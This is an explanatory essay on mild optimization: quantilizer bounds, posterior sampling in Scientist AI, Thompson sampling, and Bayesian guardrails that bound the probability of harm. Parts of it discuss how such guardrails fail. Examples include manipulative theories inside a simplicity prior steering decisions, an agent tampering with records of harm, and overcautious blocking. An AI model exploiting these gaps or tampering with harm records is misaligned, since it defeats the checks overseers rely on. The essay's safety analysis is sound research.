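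The general bound takes two steps. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a that the utility function leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer takes each action with probability γ(a)/q, because it has to scale up a total probability of q to one. Below the cutoff it takes each action with probability zero, and an action that straddles the cutoff falls in between. So for every action,

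Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. If q = 0.01 and the base distribution's expected cost is 0.000001, the limit is 0.0001. The trading example reaches this limit because its only harmful plan is also the most profitable.

Using the bound doesn't require knowing c. It holds even if an adversary chooses the hidden costs, as long as the base distribution's expected cost stays low. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorem that quantilizing is the best strategy under this assumption. This is because the adversary can put all the hidden cost on one action. If a strategy takes that action r times as often as the base does, its expected cost is r times the base's.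 The guarantee therefore depends on the highest value of r across actions, which a quantilizer caps at 1/q.

The cap also limits the risk that a quantilizer will build a maximizer to do its job. If people would do this in only one in a billion cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it in at most one in ten million. MIRI notes that this protection depends on such a step being very unlikely under the base distribution.

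### Where the quantilizer bound fails

A quantilizer's safety guarantee depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose half of the actions in the base distribution have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer may select entirely from the costly half. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

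Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, though the designer wanted it to travel. Reinforcement learning agents got high scores on all three tasks but did badly at what the designer wanted. The hopping agent, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions of Taylor's theorem. Even there, the theorem didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers were trained approximations.

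MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. One way this can happen is that increases in risk multiply across choices. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that makes three separate choices can raise the probability of a harmful sequence by a factor of 100 each time, or a million in total. If the probability of catastrophe under the base distribution is 0.000001, the upper bound becomes 1, which gives no protection. Choosing a complete plan in one step keeps the factor at 100.

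### The same test for a posterior

For a posterior, theories take the place of actions and the prior takes the place of γ. Bayes' theorem gives the ratio between the two probabilities directly:

P(H | D) / P(H) = P(D | H) / P(D)

In the guardrail example, this ratio is 0.875 for theory A, 1.05 for B and 1.4 for C. No theory's probability rises by more than 40% from the prior, so this posterior meets the same cap as a quantilizer that uses the prior as its base distribution and has a q of about 0.71.

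But the ratio has no fixed cap. Suppose almost all the prior weight is on the theory that a coin is fair, and a rival theory with a prior of 2^−100 predicts one particular sequence of 100 tosses with certainty. If that sequence comes up, the rival's likelihood is 1 and the fair coin's is 2^−100. Prior times likelihood is about 2^−100 for both, so each gets about half of the posterior. The rival's probability has risen by a factor of about 2^99. A quantilizer that could raise an action's probability this much would need a q of about 2^−99 or less, which would make its bound useless.

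When every theory either predicts the data with certainty or rules them out, posterior sampling is exactly a quantilizer. Conditioning on the data D removes the theories that don't fit and leaves the rest in their prior proportions, so sampling from the posterior means sampling from the top fraction q of the prior, ranked by fit. This fraction is the total prior weight of the theories that fit, which equals P(D). *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. The designer of a quantilizer chooses q, but in posterior sampling the data determine it, and every observation that could have turned out differently makes it smaller.

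We often want a large ratio for beliefs. A physicist who is almost certain that a particle doesn't exist should change her mind when the evidence becomes overwhelming. A system that never let a theory's probability grow by more than a factor of 100 would have to ignore most of what it learned.

Updating on data can raise a theory's weight enormously, but if the prior describes the world correctly, this rarely happens to a theory that started out very improbable. Averaged over the datasets that the prior predicts, a theory's posterior weight equals its prior weight. A theory with prior weight p can therefore reach a posterior weight of one half with probability at most 2p, because otherwise its average would exceed p. For the coin theory, this bound is 2^−99.

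This protection is weaker than the quantilizer's because it depends on how the data arise. Someone who chose which observations to include could make an improbable theory look certain. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has curated the dataset adversarially. A quantilizer's bound holds even if an adversary chooses the hidden costs, though it would also fail if someone tampered with the base distribution.

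### Why a KL penalty is a weaker limit

The variational form of Bayes' theorem includes a penalty for moving the posterior away from the prior. This penalty is a KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior probability, but the quantilizer bound requires a cap on the ratio's maximum.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines this difference for language models fine-tuned with human feedback. Developers add a KL penalty to keep the model near the texts on which the reward estimate is reliable. Earlier experiments had shown that performance on the true objective fell once the divergence grew too large. The paper proves that limiting the divergence can still fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

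An artificial example shows why. Suppose the probability that an option's error exceeds t is 1/t² for every t of at least 1, so the average error is 2. Suppose also that the errors dominate the scores, so the highest-scoring options are those with the largest errors. Three strategies then compare as follows.

| Strategy | KL from the base (nats) | Highest ratio | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
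| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 20 |
| Put 1% of the probability on the top 10^−12 of options | 0.22 | 10^10 | 20,000 |
| Put 0.1% of the probability on the top 10^−18 of options | 0.034 | 10^15 | 2,000,000 |

The quantilizer has the largest KL divergence from the base and by far the smallest error. The other two strategies behave almost exactly like the base nearly all the time, which keeps their divergence low, but they sometimes choose an option that the base would almost never choose. Their scores are very large and come almost entirely from errors.

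This trick stops working when the tails are thinner. If the probability of an error above t were exp(−t), the top 10^−12 fraction of options would have an average error of about 29, and putting 1% of the probability on them would add less than 0.3 to the overall average.

For a posterior over theories, the score is the log-likelihood. If the system calculates it exactly, the score contains no error in this sense, and the evidence justifies a theory's gain of a factor of 2^99. But the inference machine in the 2025 design may have to estimate likelihoods, and overestimating a theory's log-likelihood by about 69 nats would give it the same factor without any evidence. Errors that consistently favored one theory by only 0.00007 nats per observation would add up to that much over a million observations, and they would be hard to notice.

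### What makes a base safe

The quantilizer bound is a multiple of the base's expected cost, so it helps only if that cost is already very low. In their research agenda, Taylor and her coauthors call this the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from the base should be safe, and a random action from its top 1% should probably solve the task, but these requirements conflict for hard tasks. If only one in a billion human attempts would cure a disease, the quantilizer needs a q of around one in a billion to have a good chance of success. The bound is then a billion times the base's expected cost, and ordinary human behavior is hardly safe enough to keep that low.

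Developers also have only a model that predicts human behavior, not the true distribution. Suppose a trusted doctor would never prescribe a certain fatal dose. A sample of 10,000 of her prescriptions isn't enough to establish this, so a predictor trained on them might reasonably give the dose a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to 1%, although the doctor's own probability is zero.

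*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio coauthored, argues that a related problem affects KL penalties. It concludes that a KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced reinforcement learning agent when the base is a Bayesian predictive model of a trusted policy. Scientist AI's Predictor is supposed to be a good Bayesian predictor, so even if it is harmless when it answers questions, it may be an unsafe base for an agent that optimizes something else.

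It isn't obvious what "safe" means for a prior over theories. Unlike carrying out an action, believing a theory does no harm by itself, and a theory that predicts a pandemic could be the system's most useful one. The expected harm of a prior is therefore undefined until we say how people will use the system's answers.

The prior may need to give the true theory enough weight. If the true theory has posterior weight w, the averaged probability of harm is at least w times the true probability, because the other theories can't lower the sum. If theory C is true, the guardrail's estimate must be at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, whatever A and B predict. If the prior gave C zero weight, no evidence could raise it, since zero times any likelihood is zero. A simplicity prior gives some weight to every theory its language can express, but that weight may be tiny and the evidence may never raise it. Bengio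 and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

The danger also depends on which false theories have high weight. A theory whose mistakes serve someone's purposes could be much more dangerous than an ordinary false theory, whose mistakes are unrelated to what its users are trying to decide.

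### Manipulators inside a simple theory

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a simplicity prior could give considerable weight to theories of this kind, and Mark Xu later set out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior Is Malign*. In the Solomonoff prior, every computer program is a theory of the data it outputs, and a program of L bits has a weight of 2^−L. Bengio suggested the same formula for theories in his earlier essay. Christiano's argument has several premises, each open to dispute.

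**Short programs can contain intelligent agents.** A program that simulates a universe only has to specify its laws and not everything that later appears in it, so a short program might produce life and then civilizations if it runs for long enough. This seems plausible because our own physics looks fairly compact, but nobody knows how short such a program could be. Running it would also take an astronomical amount of computation, which the Solomonoff prior does not penalize.

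Some of the agents would want to influence the predictions. They might work out that someone elsewhere is making decisions with a simplicity prior, and that their own universe is one of the programs being considered. They could then influence those decisions by controlling their program's output. This assumes that they care about a world they can't otherwise reach. Different civilizations might also want different things, so their efforts could partly cancel out.

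To keep its weight, the agents' program has to match every observation so far. The agents could do this by simulating universes like ours and writing the results somewhere easy to specify, so that few extra bits are needed to locate the start of the output. But they would have to guess which programming language the prior uses and which data streams people feed into it. Every wrong guess wastes effort, and it is unclear how well they could guess by reasoning alone.

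The argument depends on the claim that the agents' theory could be as short as the honest one. The honest theory has to specify both the laws of our universe and where in it our data come from, which may take many bits. The agents can concentrate on data streams that important decisions depend on, so their theory might need fewer bits to single out our data. A critic can reply that the honest theory could use the same shortcut, by describing our data as "the observations given to an important predictor". Whether this fully removes the agents' advantage depends on details that nobody can calculate.

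Past data wouldn't expose the agents, because both theories fit all the observations until the agents choose to deviate. Their theory then loses weight as soon as a prediction turns out to be wrong. That would end the problem in an ordinary forecasting task, but it is less reassuring if the wrong prediction concerned an irreversible catastrophe.

The outcome is very sensitive to the difference in length. The manipulators' theory gets about 0.1% of the two theories' combined weight if it is 10 bits longer than the honest one, and about 99.9% if it is 10 bits shorter.

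The posterior weight that manipulators would need depends on whether they want to get a harmful action approved or a useful one blocked. Suppose the honest theories together give an action an 18.8% probability of harm, and the manipulators' theory gives it zero. To bring the average below the 5% threshold, the manipulators need about 73% of the posterior. To block a useful action to which the honest theories give a 1% probability of harm, they can predict certain disaster and need only about 4%. Averaging therefore protects fairly well against a minority theory that understates danger, but poorly against one that exaggerates it. An adversary could steer people's choices by blocking every alternative to the plan it prefers.

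### How the Scientist AI papers reply

Bengio and colleagues contend in the 2025 paper that the prior will favor honest theories without hidden agendas. There is a good argument for this when the agenda is added to an honest theory that already explains the data, because describing an agent who distorts one particular answer takes extra bits. Adding 20 bits would reduce the theory's prior weight by a factor of about a million without improving its fit to the data. But in Christiano's argument, the agents arise from short laws and add nothing to the theory's length, so a preference for brevity doesn't rule them out.

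A better defense is that the 2025 design gives less weight to theories that require a lot of computation, as one in which a civilization simulates our world surely would. But this disadvantage comes from the inference machine's limited resources, so it should shrink as developers add compute. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Scientist AI becomes safer with more compute. Building a penalty for running time into the prior would fix this, but it would also lower the weight of true theories that take a lot of computation to simulate.

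The 2026 design may help because its prior covers the truth or falsity of statements in natural language instead of arbitrary programs. Bengio and colleagues expect that if the Predictor explained its data with a hidden agent, that agent would appear in the statements the Explainer generates, where people could notice it. A statement such as "someone outside our universe chose these observations" would attract attention. But they concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements, which an audit of the Explainer would miss.

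They also respond to the possibility of "a posterior explaining the data through a hidden strategic actor". They argue that causing serious harm would take a coordinated pattern of errors on questions that matter to the guardrail, and that such patterns are rare among the predictors that training could produce. This response works for a network that departs from the posterior. It is harder to see how it works if the posterior itself contains such an actor. The argument counts departures from the posterior as errors, and a perfectly trained Predictor would reproduce the actor's answers without making any such errors.

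The paper handles that case mainly by assumption. It requires the prior and dataset to be purely epistemic inputs, and treats the possibility that someone engineered them to produce harmful answers as a separate concern. Its result for a perfectly trained Predictor also depends on a condition called guardrail adequacy, which requires, in effect, that the exact posterior be safe enough when deployed behind the guardrail. This condition could fail if manipulators had most of the posterior weight. The prior in Christiano's argument would cause trouble even if nobody had engineered it, so checking the developers' intentions wouldn't be enough.

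This argument concerns an ideal reasoner that considers every program, so it doesn't show that a real Scientist AI would contain such theories. A trained network would probably never find a program that simulates an alien civilization. But the safety case can't rely too heavily on that, because the network's limited search could also miss a true theory that predicts harm.

### Which definitions posterior sampling meets

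Posterior sampling is mild if mildness means spreading probability over many options instead of always taking the best one. How mild it is depends on the evidence, which can concentrate nearly all of the posterior's weight on one theory.

Posterior sampling doesn't meet the definition of a quantilizer, which requires a cap on how far any option's probability can rise above the base. Designers could add a cap, but that would mean disregarding evidence beyond a certain strength. The reason for the cap also applies less well to theories. A quantilizer has a cap because its utility function may leave out something important, which makes a very high score grounds for suspicion, whereas a very good fit to honestly collected data is usually grounds for believing a theory.

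Posterior sampling also does not fit the everyday description of mildness as not trying too hard, because a Scientist AI's developers would want it to approximate the posterior as closely as their compute allows and would regard stopping early as a source of error. Any restraint it has would come from its objective.

Reflective stability is a requirement on systems that choose actions. It does not apply to a sampler of theories, which cannot choose to build a maximizer, but it becomes relevant when the sampled objects are plans. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that if people ask the system for plans, sampling the most probable ones might mimic reward maximization. A prediction of what a very capable agent would do could well include building another optimizer, and nothing prevents that plan from having a high posterior probability.

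## Thompson sampling and how posterior samples can drive strong optimization

People can also build a posterior sampler into an agent. Thompson sampling is an old and simple way to do this. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Draw one theory at random from the posterior.
2. Take the action that would earn the most reward if that theory were true.
3. Observe the result.
4. Update the posterior and start again.

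Thompson sampling draws from the posterior without sharpening it. Under fairly broad conditions, an agent that uses this method still ends up earning nearly as much reward as possible.

Thompson sampling comes from Thompson (1933), *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*. Thompson saw no objection to letting even very limited data guide a decision that can't wait for more. He proposed choosing between two medical treatments at random, giving each with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the better one.

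### Four rounds with two treatments

Suppose a doctor has two treatments, X and Y, and starts out considering every success rate between 0 and 1 equally probable for each. A theory here is a pair of success rates, one for each treatment. For each patient, she draws a pair from the posterior and gives the treatment with the higher rate in that pair. Treating her first four patients might go as follows.

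| Patient | Drawn rate for X | Drawn rate for Y | Treatment | Result | Probability that Y is better, after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | X | failure | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.70 | Y | success | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.48 | X | success | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.81 | Y | success | 0.80 |

The last column is also the probability that the next patient will get Y, because the chance that a draw favors Y equals the posterior probability that Y is better. For the third patient, Y was ahead, but the draw happened to favor X, so X was tried again.

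Thompson sampling chooses each treatment with the probability that it is the best one, so its choices become less random as evidence builds up. If the doctor had tried each treatment 100 times, with 30 successes for X and 70 for Y, she would give X to fewer than one patient in a million. A sampler that chose treatments in proportion to their success rates would keep giving X to about 30% of patients, however strong the evidence that Y was better.

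Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, explains that he chose the rule for its symmetry. If Y is better with probability 0.8, the doctor gives Y with probability 0.8 and X with probability 0.2. Wrongly giving X and wrongly giving Y then each have probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total chance of error is 32%, compared with 20% if the doctor always gave Y. The rule therefore does worse than picking the leading treatment for the next patient alone, but it has the advantage of continuing to test a treatment that might turn out to be better.

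Thompson tried the rule with a cardboard box of ball bearings. He had dulled some of them with copper sulfate, and the order in which the bearings lined up determined the random choice. In one set of experiments, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. Over four runs of 40 trials, the useless treatment came up only 5, 9, 7 and 5 times.

### Performance in practice

Researchers mostly ignored Thompson sampling until Chapelle and Li (2011) compared it with more popular methods in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*. They measured regret, the reward an agent loses by not always taking the best action. The main alternative was UCB (upper confidence bound), which makes an optimistic estimate of each action's reward and takes the action with the highest estimate.

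In one simulation, the agent chose a million times among ten items, which were occasionally replaced with new ones. Regret was 9,105 for Thompson sampling and 24,145 for UCB. When feedback arrived only once every thousand choices, regret rose to 59,256 for Thompson sampling and 226,220 for UCB. The delay hurt UCB more because it repeated the same choice until new data came in, while Thompson sampling varied its choices.

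Chapelle and Li also had several methods choose advertisements for real page visits, with simulated clicks. Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.8%, compared with 4.1% for the best UCB variant and 32% for random choice. Always showing the ad with the highest estimated click rate had a regret of 5.0%, so most of the improvement over random choice came from estimating click rates well, and sampling added a modest amount.

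They also sharpened the posterior before drawing from it. This often lowered regret at first, but in some runs regret became very large, and average long-run regret was higher than with the unsharpened posterior. An agent with a sharpened posterior can dismiss the best action after early bad luck and rarely try it again. Leaving β at 1 keeps minority theories under consideration, as it does for a guardrail, but here that makes the agent a better maximizer in the long run.

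### A bound on regret

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved a limit on how much reward the method can lose. Their proof compares the regret in each round with what the agent learns in that round. They define the information ratio as

Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (information gained about which action is best)

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this as roughly the cost per bit of information. For Thompson sampling with K possible actions, Russo and Van Roy show that Γ is never more than K/2. The agent can therefore expect to lose a lot in a round only if it also expects to learn a lot. But there is only so much to learn. The total can't exceed H, the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best. Over T rounds, this gives

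expected regret ≤ √(½ × K × H × T)

With 10 actions equally likely to be the best, H is ln 10, or about 2.3. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is √(½ × 10 × 2.3 × 10,000), or about 339, which is 0.034 per round. Over a million rounds the bound is about 3,393, or 0.0034 per round. The average loss shrinks toward zero as the agent continues.

Russo and Van Roy also cite a result showing that, for some priors, no algorithm can keep expected regret below √(K × T) / 20, which is about 16 in the example with 10,000 rounds. That is far below 339, but both figures grow with the square root of T, so no other method can improve on that growth rate in general.

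The bound requires a finite number of actions, and the highest and lowest possible rewards can differ by at most 1. Each action's results must come from a distribution that stays the same from round to round, so nothing the agent does can change its later options. The agent must also draw from the exact posterior. The bound is an average over the prior, so the regret could be larger if the truth had very low probability under the prior.

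### Environments that the agent can change

Most real decisions affect later options. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) allows for this by having each theory describe a whole environment, including how it responds to any sequence of actions. The agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future reward, and then draws again. This period is finite because rewards in the distant future count for less.

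They prove that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the value of the best policy shrinks to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an intuition for this by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups:

- In some, the best policy is also nearly the best in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm.
- Others promise more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent acts on one of these, the reward falls short and the environment loses weight.
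- The rest promise too little. They lose weight when the agent draws a better environment and earns more than they predicted.

The theorem assumes that the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. It also assumes that the set of candidate environments is countable, meaning they could be put in a numbered list, but this set can be as large as the set of all computable environments. The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes, and it allows the agent to make occasional bad mistakes as long as they become less and less probable.

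To limit total regret, Leike and colleagues need a further condition, which they call recoverability. Roughly, an agent that has acted badly must still be able to regain most of the value by switching to the best policy. They also restrict how quickly future rewards lose importance. Under these conditions, the average regret per step goes to zero, as it does in Russo and Van Roy's analysis.

### What this means for mildness

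Drawing theories from a posterior doesn't by itself make a system mild. Thompson sampling draws theories in proportion to their posterior weight, yet in the long run it earns nearly the maximum reward, which a mild system would not do.

The conditions on the theorems do little to weaken this argument, because it needs only one kind of case where posterior sampling leads to strong optimization, and the two-treatment problem is such a case. The conditions matter more for judging how capable a real agent of this kind would be. For example, all of its theories might be false, or it might take far too long to learn.

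In the earlier trading example, a quantilizer would very rarely choose the most profitable plan, which causes a crash. Once a Thompson sampling agent has learned which plan is the most profitable, it chooses that plan almost every time. The method has no base distribution of actions, so how often a human trader would have chosen the plan makes no difference.

An example from Leike and colleagues suggests that the agent isn't mild even early on, while its choices are still random. Suppose there are 101 buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the others gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Under every theory, the best button is one of the hundred unknown ones, so the agent never presses the first. It tries about 50 buttons on average before it finds the one that gives 1. Over 100 rounds, it loses about 50 points for the sake of an extra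 0.01 per round, while an agent that kept pressing the first button would lose 1 point in total. A satisficer that accepted 0.99 would have pressed the first button from the start. According to *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018), Russo and Van Roy later developed an alternative to Thompson sampling that aims for satisficing actions.

Thompson sampling began as a heuristic. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that the method doesn't derive from standard optimization principles such as dynamic programming, and investigates what it optimizes. But an agent can optimize strongly even if nobody designed its algorithm by writing down an objective and solving for the maximum.

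### Where the maximization happens

In Thompson sampling, the maximizing happens when the agent takes the action that is best under the sampled theory, not when it draws the theory. If the agent drew the same theories but only reported what each one predicts, it would no longer optimize anything in the world. A Scientist AI is meant to work like this, with no step that chooses actions to earn a reward. So the results for Thompson sampling show that someone could build a strong optimizer around a Scientist AI's sampler, for example by adding a loop that uses the samples to choose actions, but they don't show that the Scientist AI itself would be a strong optimizer.

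The maximizing step can be hard to see, however. Russo and Van Roy define Thompson sampling by its output, an action chosen with the posterior probability that it is the best. Suppose a user asks a Scientist AI which of several plans would make the most money, has it sample an answer from the posterior, and carries out that plan. If the user keeps doing this and feeds the results back in, the user and the system together are doing Thompson sampling. Neither has run any code that looks like an optimizer, because the maximization is in the user's request for the most profitable plan.

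Thompson sampling is only efficient if the agent can efficiently find the best action under a given theory, which could be very difficult. With two treatments, this is easy because the agent only has to compare two numbers. But finding the best business plan or research program under a theory might take as much work as finding the theory, and a good posterior sampler wouldn't automatically do that work.

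On the other hand, the sampler may not need to be very accurate. In the advertising experiment, Chapelle and Li used a rough approximation that treated the model's parameters as independent, and Thompson sampling still did better than the other methods tested. An agent that acts and observes the results can correct many of its errors as it goes, but a guardrail against catastrophe has far fewer chances to do so. Developers might therefore get a capable agent from a sampler that is still too inaccurate to serve as a guardrail.

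### Exploration and irreversible mistakes

The random draws also make the agent explore. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field, explains that when the posterior is uncertain, the agent automatically tries many different actions. This is useful when mistakes do little harm. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) covers applications such as product recommendation and finding the shortest route, where a bad choice usually means a lost sale or a few lost minutes.

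Exploration is much more dangerous where one mistake can be permanent. Leike and colleagues warn that their optimality result gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. An agent in a trap it can't escape counts as optimal, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. Worse, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains something valuable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) develops this into a theorem. Such agents must "try everything" infinitely often, so each eventually either gets destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction.

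The three theories from the guardrail example show how quickly this can go wrong. Suppose an agent uses Thompson sampling each day to decide whether to take the proposed action. The action's benefits outweigh the 1% chance of serious harm under theories A and B, but not the 90% chance under C. The agent draws A or B with probability 0.8 and acts. If it draws C, it holds back and learns nothing, so the next day's draw is just as likely to favor acting. The chance that it still hasn't acted after three days is 0.2³, or less than 1%. If C is true, the agent will probably cause serious harm the first time it acts, before it can learn from the result.

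## Averaging over theories to estimate harm

The agent in that example goes wrong because it acts on one theory at a time. A guardrail that averaged over the three theories would estimate an 18.8% probability of harm every day and block the action each time. This averaging is the use of the posterior most closely tied to safety in the Scientist AI proposals.

### Several readings of one instruction

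Averaging can also cover the possible meanings of an instruction. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that commits to one reading may choose one with a loophole. They want a Scientist AI to keep every plausible reading and estimate the expected probability of harm across all of them.

Suppose a company forbids its AI agent to delete customer records, and the agent proposes to delete an archive of closed accounts. If "customer" means current customers only, the deletion has a 1% chance of breaking the rule. If it includes former customers, the chance is 95%. A guardrail that gives the broader reading a weight of 20% gets an average of

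0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.198

or about 20%, and blocks the deletion at a 5% threshold. With a weight of only 3% on the broader reading, the average is 3.8% and the deletion goes ahead.

The paper describes two rules for cases like the second one. Its argument for the Bayesian approach relies on the average. Its section on guardrails uses a rule close to assuming the worst, in which the system estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation. If an interpretation with a weight of 3% counts as plausible, that probability is at least 95%, and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

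### Bounding the true probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people to compare averaging estimates of harm with using the highest one. Each member has a different theory, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging gives each member an equal vote, so it can understate the harm if the member who is right belongs to a minority that foresees it. Using the highest estimate is safe because the correct theory's estimate can't be higher.

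Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues look for one that is both plausible and cautious. For a proposed action x, they choose the theory H with the largest value of

P(H | D) × P(harm | H, x)

and use its probability of harm. In the three-theory example the products are 0.005, 0.003 and 0.18, so the guardrail would choose theory C and report 90%.

They prove that after some number of observations N, the theory chosen in this way always predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. As data accumulate, the posterior weight of the true theory approaches one, so it eventually stays above the weight of every other theory. From then on, another theory can have a larger product of posterior weight and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm.

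The result requires the observations to be independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. The theories must fit in a numbered list, and no two of them can give the same probabilities to all observations. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero.

The theorem gives no value for N, and before that point the cautious choice can fail badly. Suppose the true theory predicts a 90% chance of harm but has a weight of only 1%, while a rival with a weight of 99% predicts 2%. The products are 0.009 and 0.0198, so the guardrail chooses the rival and reports 2%. The average, 2.9%, would also let the action through. More data might never correct this if the theories are causal models that predict the same observations but different effects of interventions. This is why the theorem excludes theories with identical predictions.

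### When the data depend on the agent

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. Bengio and colleagues have a second set of results that covers dependent data and also allows theories with identical predictions.

These results depend on how far the weight of the true theory can fall. After each observation z, the ratio of a rival's weight to the true theory's weight changes by a factor of P(z | rival) / P(z | truth). Averaged over the observations that the true theory generates, this factor is

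Σ P(z | truth) × P(z | rival) / P(z | truth) = Σ P(z | rival) ≤ 1

so on average no rival gains on the truth. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior. If its prior is 1%, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that its weight ever falls below 0.05%.

It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the largest product from the earlier formula, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. With the same numbers, the divisor is 0.0005. Guaranteeing a true probability of harm below 5% would require the largest product to be below 0.000025, and few useful actions would meet that threshold.

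A tighter bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory on a shortlist. To make the shortlist, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the shortlist, and the bound is never lower than the true probability of harm.

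For theories A, B and C, the shares are 1, 0.375 and 0.2. With α = 0.1, all three make the shortlist, and the guardrail's estimated probability of harm is 90%. Raising α to 0.25 removes C from the shortlist and lowers the estimate to 1%.

Developers don't know the prior of the true theory, which they would need to choose α safely. Under a simplicity prior, a theory 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of ordinary text, has a prior of 2^−1000, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about 10^−302. With α that small, the shortlist would probably contain some theory that predicts disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories might wrongly predict harm however much data the system has. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior could help.

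The shortlist can help when an agent might tamper with the records of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two theories, and with a small enough α both are likely to stay on the shortlist. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Blocking it is important because after a successful attempt, the data would start to favor the second theory.

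### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers. Each lever has a visible code of ten zeros and ones. A hidden code of the same length determines which positions are worth a point, and random noise shifts each reward up or down. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden codes is a theory. The agent chooses levers at random but favors those it expects to give higher rewards.

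If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game is over. The most lucrative levers are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. A game lasts at most 25 rounds and ends early if the guardrail blocks every lever. The results cover 10,000 games at various thresholds:

- A guardrail that knew the hidden code prevented nearly all explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at a threshold of 10%.
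- The posterior average prevented all explosions at low thresholds and allowed many at higher ones. The agent generally earned less than with the guardrail that knew the code.
- With α close to 1, the shortlist rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent survived but earned little.
- With intermediate values of α, the shortlist performed much like the average. Sometimes it did better on both reward and survival, and sometimes worse on both.
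- The cautious choice designed for independent data was about as conservative as the shortlist with a low α, although its assumptions didn't hold in this game.

The explosions at a threshold of 10% could have occurred even if the first guardrail made no errors, because risk accumulates over a series of actions. If an agent takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

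The average did about as well as a well-tuned shortlist, but the game favored the average. The hidden codes were equally likely, as the prior assumed, and the game was one of the "toy settings" where exact Bayesian calculation is possible, according to Bengio in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. The game therefore didn't test the average with wrong weights, which is when assuming the worst should help most.

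The experiment also shows how a guarantee can mislead. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α would have to be below about 0.00005 to guarantee that the shortlist's estimate is high enough 95% of the time. At larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than guaranteed, but this good overall record came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

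### What caution costs

To illustrate the trade-off with an artificial example, suppose a guardrail uses 100 equally plausible theories, one of which is true. Each theory assigns a 90% probability of harm to a random 2% of actions, chosen independently for each theory, and zero to the rest. An action is dangerous if the true theory assigns it a 90% probability of harm, and safe otherwise.

| The guardrail blocks an action if | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
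|---|---|---|
| the average exceeds 5% | 1.5% | 95% |
| the average exceeds 1% | 59% | 14% |
| the highest estimate exceeds 5% | 86% | 0% |

Real theories would overlap more than these do, so more than one would often predict harm from a dangerous action, and both rules would make fewer mistakes.

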